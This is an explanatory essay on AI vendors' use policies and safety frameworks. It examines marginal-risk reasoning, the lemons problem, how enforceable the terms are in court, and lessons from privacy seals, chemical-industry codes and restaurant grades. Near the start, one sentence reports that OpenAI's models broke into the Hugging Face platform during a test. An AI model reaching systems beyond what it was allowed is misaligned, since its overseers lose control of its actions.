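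The clause may change soon. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on September 1, according to *Path to Astra*, which declared Astra the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. The company was tightening its safeguards at the time, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

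Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which is close to the displacement argument. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its older commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

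Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, even if every other developer drops theirs.

Anthropic also commits to being stricter in two situations with models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make that argument about their own models, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and again delay if necessary. Displacement matters least in these situations, because misusers either have no comparable model to switch to or would face strong safeguards on competitors' models too.

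When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

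Google and Meta have used similar reasoning. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It has revised the framework twice since, most recently in 2026. Meta included marginal risk in the thresholds of its own February 2025 framework by considering whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's work when it decided to track only dangers that people couldn't already bring about with existing tools.

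### Small steps that add up

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises an objection to judging each release this way: many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk nearly doubles after 14 releases.

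A fixed baseline partly solves this problem, because the fourteenth model still looks dangerous next to the tools of 2021 even if it is barely more dangerous than the thirteenth. But if a company chooses its safeguards by looking at what competitors released last month, the small increases in danger can still add up.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. It warns that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

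### When each vendor can cite the others

If each vendor considers only the effect of its own safeguards, every vendor may also end up doing nothing. Suppose two vendors are the only suppliers of equally good models, and misusers do 100 units of harm. If one vendor blocks the misuse, the misusers move to the other and the harm stays at 100. If both block it, the harm falls to zero. But while neither blocks it, each can correctly calculate that a safeguard of its own would prevent no harm, so both leave the misuse alone.

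In the same example, a vendor has a reason to go first. Once one vendor blocks the misuse, a safeguard at the other would prevent all 100 units, so the second vendor can no longer claim that its choice makes no difference. A restriction with no immediate effect can therefore make the next one far more valuable. This reasoning fails, and the displacement argument is strongest, if a third supplier has already published the weights of an equally good model, because misusers can keep using that model whatever the two vendors do.

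OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor it cites would prevent some of this. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a careless competitor's, that competitor couldn't use OpenAI as an excuse to go lower. But careful developers could still lower their standards most of the way to the least careful developer's, and outsiders would struggle to check which company was more protective.

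In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. That seems right, but this honesty also makes the excuse more respectable, and vendors competing for customers already have commercial reasons to want one.

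### What a restriction can do when misusers can switch

Even a small inconvenience deters some people. Suppose finding and setting up another model costs a scammer $200 in time and computer rental. Ninety amateurs who each expect to make $50 give up, while ten professionals who each expect to make $5,000 carry on. The restriction has stopped 90% of the scammers but only about 8% of the money they would have taken. Inconvenience prevents more of the harm when amateurs do most of the damage. For example, a teenager who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may not bother to install another model.

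Bans can also produce evidence of misuse. A vendor that investigates an account before closing it can learn what the person was attempting and which other accounts they controlled, then warn the targets, the police or other vendors. Most of this evidence comes from monitoring, which a vendor could do without banning anyone. The restriction matters mainly because vendors have little reason to look for uses they permit.

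The other benefit is delay. Stout, who opposes export controls on AI, accepts that a country can gain time from them, but argues that their value depends on how it uses that time. Suppose a new ability would let misusers do 10 units of harm a month, and permissive models take six months to match it. A restriction prevents 60 units of harm even if every misuser switches as soon as they can. That is a quarter of the harm over two years, so *s* is 0.75, not 1. If restricted models keep improving and permissive ones stay six months behind, misusers get each new ability six months late.

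Restrictions may delay misuse only briefly. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability is "unlikely to remain concentrated" in a few leading American laboratories for long. A vendor can try to use that time to improve its safeguards while holding back its models. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). How much misuse the pause delays depends on how soon another developer releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

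## The case that an unchecked policy tells customers nothing

The arguments about sorting and displacement both assume that restrictive vendors enforce their rules. If a vendor publishes a ban on malware but doesn't enforce it, criminals have no reason to leave, so the ban doesn't separate them from other customers, move misuse elsewhere, or reduce it.

Vendors that don't enforce their policies may also make it harder for others to keep enforcing theirs. If honest customers can't tell which vendors enforce their policies, they have no reason to pay more for enforcement, so a vendor that spends money on it is at a disadvantage.

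### Akerlof's market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. Owners know whether their cars are any good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average car on the market is then worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide to keep them.

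The same could happen with AI vendors. Suppose half of them enforce their use policies and half don't. A business might prefer a vendor that enforces its policy, because a scandal over other customers' misuse could disrupt the service. Say an enforcing vendor's service is worth 100 to the business and costs 90 to provide, while a non-enforcing vendor's is worth 60 and costs 50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 80. At that price, non-enforcing vendors make 30 on each sale, but enforcing vendors lose 10 and leave the market. Buyers then know that only non-enforcing vendors remain, and pay no more than 60.

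The market can survive if enough vendors enforce their policies. If a share *q* of them does, buyers will pay 60 + 40*q*, which covers the enforcing vendors' cost of 90 when *q* is at least 0.75. With four in five vendors enforcing, the price is 92 and each of them makes a profit of 2. But any one of them could stop enforcing, save 40 and still charge 92, since buyers wouldn't notice. A car owner can't change a car's quality so easily, so the AI market may be less stable than Akerlof's used-car market.

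A vendor that stops enforcing its policy may not even hurt its customers. In this example, enforcement costs 40 and the buyer values it at 40, so buyer and vendor share a gain of 10 with or without it. If the price falls along with the quality, neither of them loses anything, but the people whom misusers target are worse off.

Some vendors with strict policies remain in the market. Customers choose a model mainly for its ability and price, so a vendor with an excellent model can stay in business even if customers don't reward it for enforcing its policy. The lemons problem should be worse among vendors whose models are nearly interchangeable.

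### How silence can reveal the worst vendors

Good sellers can escape Akerlof's problem by proving that they are good. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed how far this could go. In their models, sellers can stay silent about quality but can't lie about it, for example because buyers can check any claim.

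Suppose four vendors enforce their policies to different degrees, which makes their services worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers. If none of them discloses how well it enforces its policy, buyers pay each the average, 70. The best vendor can prove its quality and charge 100. Buyers will then pay each of the others 60, the average value of the remaining three services.

| Vendors still silent | What buyers pay a silent vendor | Who discloses next |
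|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60 and 40 | 70 | The vendor worth 100 |
| 80, 60 and 40 | 60 | The vendor worth 80 |
| 60 and 40 | 50 | The vendor worth 60 |
| 40 | 40 | Nobody, since the last vendor gains nothing |

Each vendor that discloses its quality lowers the average quality among those still silent, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unraveling. Eventually buyers can take silence as proof of the lowest quality, even though no law has forced anyone to disclose.

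Unraveling stops early if disclosure is expensive. If proving its quality costs 15, the vendor worth 60 keeps only 45 after disclosing, so it stays silent alongside the worst vendor and collects 50. Unraveling also stops early if buyers don't notice silence. Suppose disclosure is free, but six in ten buyers never wonder why a vendor is silent. They pay it 70, the average for the whole market, while the other four pay 50. The vendor worth 60 then gets an average of 62 by staying silent, compared with 60 by disclosing. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that real sellers also disclose selectively, bury bad news or make their products confusing to compare.

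Buyers also have to care about the quality in question. Otherwise, the best vendor can't charge more for proving it, and the process never starts.

### Why use policies don't unravel

A published use policy doesn't count as disclosure in Grossman and Milgrom's sense, because careless vendors can publish one too. They also have a reason to, since they can point to the policy when someone blames them for what a customer did. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found a similar protection in the terms attached to 86 AI tools, virtually all of which let the company demand compensation from users who break their promises about copyright.

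The wording of a policy doesn't help buyers much either, since vendors can copy it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compared licences that restrict how people may use a model and found that some contain almost identical language. For example, the licences for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the BigScience research project's BLOOM have similar clauses on harassment.

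Proving enforcement is much harder than publishing a rule. A vendor could report how many accounts it closed, but a high number might mean strict enforcement or a lot of misuse. Buyers would learn more from the amount of misuse the vendor missed, which the vendor doesn't know. The vendor also has a good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because publishing them could help people evade them.

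Outsiders can at least test which requests a model refuses. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though vendors' terms restricted it. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because OpenAI's policy at the time allowed tailored advice if a qualified professional reviewed it, and a model can't detect whether one will.

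Developers of open-weight models often can't prove that users comply with their restrictions. McDuff's team looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that about 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions made up 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for standard open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether anyone obeys the restrictions as "severely lacking". Software can detect a particular model in a program more easily than it can detect what someone is doing with the model.

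Few buyers are likely to notice what a vendor leaves out about enforcement. Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study of internet users in which only 0.2% clicked through to a site's terms. All 86 of the AI tools had terms of some kind, so a buyer who checks only whether a vendor has published rules will see nothing suspicious. They would have to read the terms and look for what is missing. A large company's lawyers might do this before signing a contract, but someone opening a chatbot account almost certainly won't.

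Even a buyer who knew exactly how well a vendor enforced its policy might not pay for enforcement, because misuse harms third parties. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes may crash it. But if an AI vendor ignores phishing, the victims are the strangers who receive the emails, and a law firm that uses the same model to draft contracts loses nothing.

Suppose enforcement still costs 40 per customer, but the buyer values it at only 5, while it spares other people 60 in losses. The enforcing vendor's service is now worth 65 to the buyer and costs 90 to provide, so the vendor can't sell it at a profit, even if reliable disclosure solves Akerlof's problem by showing buyers exactly what they are getting. Enforcement would be worthwhile overall, since its total benefit of 65 exceeds its cost of 40, but 60 of that benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

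Buyers also disagree about which vendors are best, whereas in Grossman and Milgrom's models everyone prefers higher quality. A bank may want strict enforcement, a security researcher may expect it to bring more mistaken refusals, and a scammer would use a reliable ranking of vendors to find the most careless one.

Some customers care about misuse by others, particularly companies and public agencies that would be embarrassed by a supplier's scandal. Governments can also give vendors a reason to care. Texas has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Suits like this could make it expensive for vendors to mislead the public about safety. But Texas accuses the company of giving users harmful advice and addicting children to its chatbot. Those harms fall on the product's users, who already have some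 reason to avoid it. People harmed by someone else's use of the product, such as phishing victims, would need a different kind of case.

### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose when they risk picking a bad AI system. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Each correct answer earned about ten US cents.

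The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. One set of participants saw only the systems' names. Another saw accuracy labels, which were high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. With six lemons, for example, six systems had high labels, including two lemons, and the four systems with low labels were all lemons. A final group had nine lemons and also saw a rating of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the only good one.

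Without labels, participants chose lemons about as often as if they had picked at random. They got feedback after every decision but learned little from it. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

| Lemons out of ten | What participants could see | Change in odds of choosing a lemon | Change in coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
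| 3 | Accuracy | −91% | +36.4 |
| 6 | Accuracy | −60% | +23.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | −55% | +8.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | −99.7% | +91.4 |

The changes are relative to participants who faced the same number of lemons without labels. The odds cover only delegated decisions. A gain of 36.4 coins equals a little over one extra correct answer in ten, and a gain of 91.4 coins equals about three. With accuracy labels, participants who faced six lemons did about as well as those who faced three.

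Accuracy labels didn't significantly change how often people delegated, so the benefit came from choosing better systems. Participants who could identify the good system with certainty still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned 147 fewer coins on average than if they had always delegated.

The results suggest that an imperfect label can help buyers a lot, as long as lemons don't dominate the market, but they probably overstate how much a label for enforcement would help. The researchers made sure every label was accurate, and participants who chose badly lost money and found out immediately. A company choosing an AI vendor can't be sure that claims about enforcement are true, usually loses nothing if they are false, and may never find out. The researchers also simulated the sellers and fixed the price, so the experiment tested only the buyers' side of Akerlof's model and couldn't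 show good vendors leaving the market or deciding to disclose.

### What vendors can enforce in court

Enforcement would be easier to see if vendors took rule-breakers to court, since lawsuits are mostly public. Henderson and Lemley, a Princeton computer scientist and a Stanford law professor, doubt that many such suits would succeed. When they wrote in 2025, vendors had closed some accounts, but they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction over its rules on responsible use, even where the misuse was obvious. The licences of popular image models effectively banned fake sexual images of real people, yet the developers didn't sue the people who made such images. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used modified open models to make them.

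A copyright licence works because copying a protected work without permission is illegal, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or most of its output. If they are right, threatening to withdraw the licence for an open-weight model gives its developer little leverage over users.

Contract law looks more promising, because US courts generally accept that someone who clicks "I agree" has made a contract. But a contract binds only the people who entered into it. Open-weight models are often re-uploaded by third parties with the terms changed or removed, and people who download those copies may never agree to anything. Federal copyright law can also override contracts that would create something like a copyright where none exists, and courts disagree about how often it does. Henderson and Lemley think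 courts are most likely to enforce narrow, specific bans on harmful uses and least likely to enforce bans on building competing models.

Vendors can't easily treat rule-breaking as hacking either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who misuse a computer system they are allowed to enter don't violate the federal hacking law. Vendors also have reason to avoid a test case, because many train their models on data taken from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened terms of use could help those websites sue them.

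Newman and Sawicki take the terms more seriously and warn that they can "eliminate entire causes of action". But the terms that worry them most protect companies against claims from users. A company that can use its terms as a defence won't necessarily win when it sues someone for breaking them.

At least two companies have now gone to court over misuse. In July 2026 xAI, now SpaceXSI, sued a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, the first such case (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI was also facing suits that argued it was responsible for what Grok produces, which gave it another reason to blame a user. Because the material is already illegal, a victory might not help a vendor enforce a ban on something lawful, such as political campaigning.

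Microsoft sued a network that had used stolen login details to break into customers' AI accounts (Microsoft, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). A court granted a restraining order and an injunction, which led to the seizure of a website the group used (eWeek, *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI*). The case doesn't contradict Henderson and Lemley, who had expected lawsuits over bypassed logins to go better than lawsuits over violated terms of use.

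McDuff and colleagues agree that courts haven't tested use restrictions in licences, but they want to make the restrictions work. They suggest better ways for the public to report violations and hidden markers that identify a model or its output. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) also calls for statutes, on the grounds that a company's terms can't withstand sustained economic and geopolitical pressure.

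Terms that nobody enforces can still change behaviour, sometimes for the worse. A company may obey a doubtful rule because it doesn't want to pay lawyers, even if it would win. Henderson and Lemley worry in particular about the effect on researchers. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent its safety measures and makes no exception for people studying them in good faith. The rule may therefore stop careful researchers from testing the model without stopping criminals.

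### Bans that need no court

The weakness of these contracts matters much less for a vendor that hosts its own model, because it can delete a misuser's account without going to court, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer that had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. But Henderson and Lemley found it unclear how closely vendors were monitoring their customers. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban anyone this way and has to rely on the courts.

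Misusers learn about account bans that honest customers rarely hear about. A scammer can find out how strict a vendor is by requesting some scam emails and seeing whether the vendor bans the account. Scammers may also tell each other what they find. A policy can therefore drive away risky customers even if honest ones have never read it and wouldn't believe it if they had.

The lemons problem still affects how much misuse vendors stop, because it reduces the commercial reward for enforcement. A vendor that closes thousands of scammers' accounts loses their fees and pays for the monitoring, but can't easily charge its other customers more for the stricter enforcement. It needs some other reason to continue, such as fear of regulation or the principles of the people who run it.

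## What trust seals and voluntary labels show

An outside organisation could help buyers tell careful AI vendors from careless ones by checking the vendors and giving a seal to those that pass. Other industries have tried similar schemes for decades. Buyers learned a lot from some of them, but the best-known seal on the early web went to untrustworthy sites more often than to trustworthy ones.

### Privacy seals on the web

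In the late 1990s, someone who gave a website their email address couldn't easily tell whether they would get a newsletter or hundreds of spam messages. TRUSTe and BBBOnline sold privacy seals that sites could show on their sign-up and checkout pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

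Seals like these are open to adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people it should keep out, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, worked out a test for it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

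**P(trustworthy | seal) = P(trustworthy) × P(seal | trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)**

The left side is the probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy. P(seal) is the share of all sites that have the seal, which is an average of the shares among trustworthy and untrustworthy sites. If the share is higher among trustworthy sites, the last two terms multiply P(trustworthy) by more than 1, so a site with the seal is more likely than the average site to be trustworthy. If the share is lower among trustworthy sites, a site with the seal is less likely than average to be trustworthy.

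Suppose 90 of 100 sites are trustworthy. If 27 of those and one of the ten untrustworthy sites have a seal, a site with the seal is trustworthy 96% of the time. If nine trustworthy sites and three untrustworthy ones have it, that falls to 75%. Most sites with the seal are still trustworthy in the second case, but a visitor would do better to pick from all 100 sites at random, because 90% of them are trustworthy.

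For the test, Edelman used data on site behavior from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up at each site with a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. The systems also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware, software that secretly tracks its user. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He compared sites with and without seals among about half a million of the most visited sites.

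| Sites | Total | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal (about 0.38% compared with 0.17%). One member, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single registration there led to 485 emails a week. Another, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

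TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated check. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. It also persisted after adjustments for a site's popularity and type.

BBBOnline looks much better in the table, but this could easily be luck, since three of its sites failed and about seven would have at the average rate. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimate for BBBOnline turned negative, but it was also too imprecise to mean much. The study is therefore strong evidence against TRUSTe's seal but only weak evidence for BBBOnline's.

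BBBOnline checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe, which relied mostly on sites' self-assessments. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau (a business association that handles customer complaints), have a satisfactory complaints record and follow about three dozen rules. But these checks were slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy seals and built up a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding Reliability seal had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

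If a seal is worse than useless, visitors should eventually ignore it and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that some visitors learn slowly. A seal that begins with reputable members, such as Microsoft, keeps its reputation for a while after less reputable members join, and those members profit in the meantime. He therefore expected the quality of TRUSTe's members to fall over time.

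Old membership lists fit this prediction. In January 1998, TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2000, 1.8% of its 1,467 sites were untrustworthy, and by January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554. Edelman had no record of sites' past behaviour, so he judged them all by recent behaviour. That makes the trend less certain, because a dishonest site that had since closed may not have counted against the early lists. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison because it covers TRUSTe's whole list, not just its most visited members.

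### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC's case

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something first. It also objected to the study's use of SiteAdvisor, which it said sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

The 12% rejection rate is weak evidence that sites with the seal are honest, because a certifier can reject bad applicants and still end up with a bad group of members. Suppose a market has 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. Honest sites see little need for a seal, so only 45 of them apply, while 20 dishonest sites do. The certifier rejects eight applicants, or about 12%, all of them dishonest. Of the 57 sites that get the seal, 12 are dishonest, which is 21%, compared with 10% of the whole market.

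The objection to SiteAdvisor is stronger, because TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site sent. A site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answered that visitors see a seal as a general sign of good conduct, regardless of what its rules cover. SiteAdvisor also applied the same tests to sites without the seal, so its strictness alone can't explain why TRUSTe's members did worse.

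TRUSTe replied that, of the four sites Edelman had named on his blog, two had left the programme, one was still certified, and one had never had a seal but had appeared on the membership list by mistake. Removing that last site would lower the untrustworthy share from 5.4% to 5.3%. In a comment under the reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, acknowledged that some companies were out of the programme because Edelman, an outside researcher, had pointed them out.

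The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual checks on certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, although its website promised a check every year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 in November 2014. It didn't admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), though its chief executive regretted not living up to "our own standards".

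The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The order forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, and each violation could cost it up to $16,000. The case shows that TRUSTe would often not have known if the unchecked companies had mistreated anyone, but the FTC didn't allege that they had.

### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI than websites are. Pollution, like most AI misuse, harms people who never bought anything from the company responsible, while a website's spam annoys its own visitors.

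An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that all members had to adopt. Members had to reduce pollution, but they set their own targets and reported their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it hadn't expelled any when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

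King and Lenox used mandatory government pollution reports from 3,606 American plants, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so that second analysis relied on few cases.

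This differs somewhat from what Edelman found. The association imposed the code on its existing members, so dirty companies may have joined years earlier for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

They also found that the industry improved faster after the code began, but members kept roughly their old pace while non-members sped up. The code may have drawn attention to companies that hadn't signed it. If so, members got some protection from criticism without doing much extra.

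A comparison of members with non-members can't easily separate what the code did from the kind of company that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to do so by looking at companies with several plants. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The code then costs Dow less to follow, so Dow is more likely to join, but the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana is then more likely to be due to membership. (This assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana.)

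Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year. An earlier version, with fewer plants, mostly found no effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

### Whether outside checks fixed it

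Critics of Responsible Care had an obvious remedy, outside checks on members, and the association eventually adopted it. From 2005 it required members to get certified by a third party. It also set up a system for disciplining companies that didn't comply.

King thought the reforms had worked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a 2005 article he co-wrote, which reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article came out the year certification became compulsory, so its data can't cover much of the new regime.

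Later studies covered more years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

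These results suggest that not every outside audit is effective. A likely reason is that the original code regulated procedures rather than pollution. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme, a trained manager and a target even if its plants' emissions aren't falling. An audit of an AI vendor could have the same flaw if it checked for a use policy and an enforcement team but didn't measure how much misuse got through.

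The nuclear industry's scheme seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite work by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American plants. The institute twice passed its own critical assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had few companies and little price competition, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of a shutdown contributed. AI vendors compete much harder, and few face a regulator that could shut them down.

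### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't depend on their hygiene scores. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

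Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Inspectors still issued cards there, but restaurants could choose whether to display them. The effect on hygiene scores differed only slightly between these restaurants and those that had to display their cards. The unraveling model predicts roughly this result, since customers can infer a poor grade when they see no card. But the owners may have expected display to become compulsory, as it did in most of these cities within a year.

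Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient. Jin and Leslie's main evidence against this was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this result doesn't hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, which made the following period look healthier. The same method also found an apparent effect in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading. The evidence that customers responded to the cards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that kitchens became cleaner.

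### Labels that sellers could leave off

Salad dressing is a good test of voluntary disclosure because a nutrition label is cheap and believable. Manufacturers could choose whether to include one until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory on most American food. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses supermarket sales records from before and after the law. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most higher-fat ones didn't.

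Up to that point, the evidence had fit the unraveling model well. But fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, so unraveling had stopped long before only the fattiest were left without labels. When the law required labels on these dressings, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly. Evidently, at least some shoppers had not assumed that a missing label meant the highest fat content.

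An experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, points to the same weakness. In a simple game, a sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who stayed silent predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately on average, so they knew what they could safely withhold.

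Companies that buy AI services rarely get feedback on how well a vendor enforces its use restrictions, unlike diners, who learn something about a restaurant when its food makes them ill. These companies are therefore likely to put too much trust in a vendor that publishes nothing about its enforcement.

### Checks, expulsion, payment and legal duties

Entry checks help most when they measure the harm itself. Health inspectors looked at the kitchen, and nutrition labels listed the amount of fat. By contrast, TRUSTe accepted sites' descriptions of their own practices, and Responsible Care certified companies against a code of management procedures. BBBOnline's stricter checks may have kept bad sites out, but this is a guess because the evidence covers only 287 sites.

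Certifiers expel members less often than most schemes' rules suggest. A certifier that expels a member loses a customer and admits that its earlier check failed. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its reply, TRUSTe mentioned at least one public expulsion, of Gratis Internet, which the New York Attorney General later sued for selling 7.2 million users' details.

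Grades avoid much of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether to expel a business from a scheme. Los Angeles restaurants got about two inspections a year, and those with dirty kitchens received a worse grade card. AI vendors could be rated the same way, with scores that fall when testers find more misuse, whereas a seal would stay up until someone was willing to remove it.

BBBOnline charged sites up to $7,000 and TRUSTe charged them up to $7,999 a year, so payment by sellers can't by itself explain why one seal did worse than the other. Critics of seals often blame this arrangement, under which TRUSTe could earn nothing from a site it refused. But Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that payment by sellers can make a market more transparent than payment by buyers, because when sellers are expected to buy certificates, buyers can draw conclusions about a seller that hasn't bought one.

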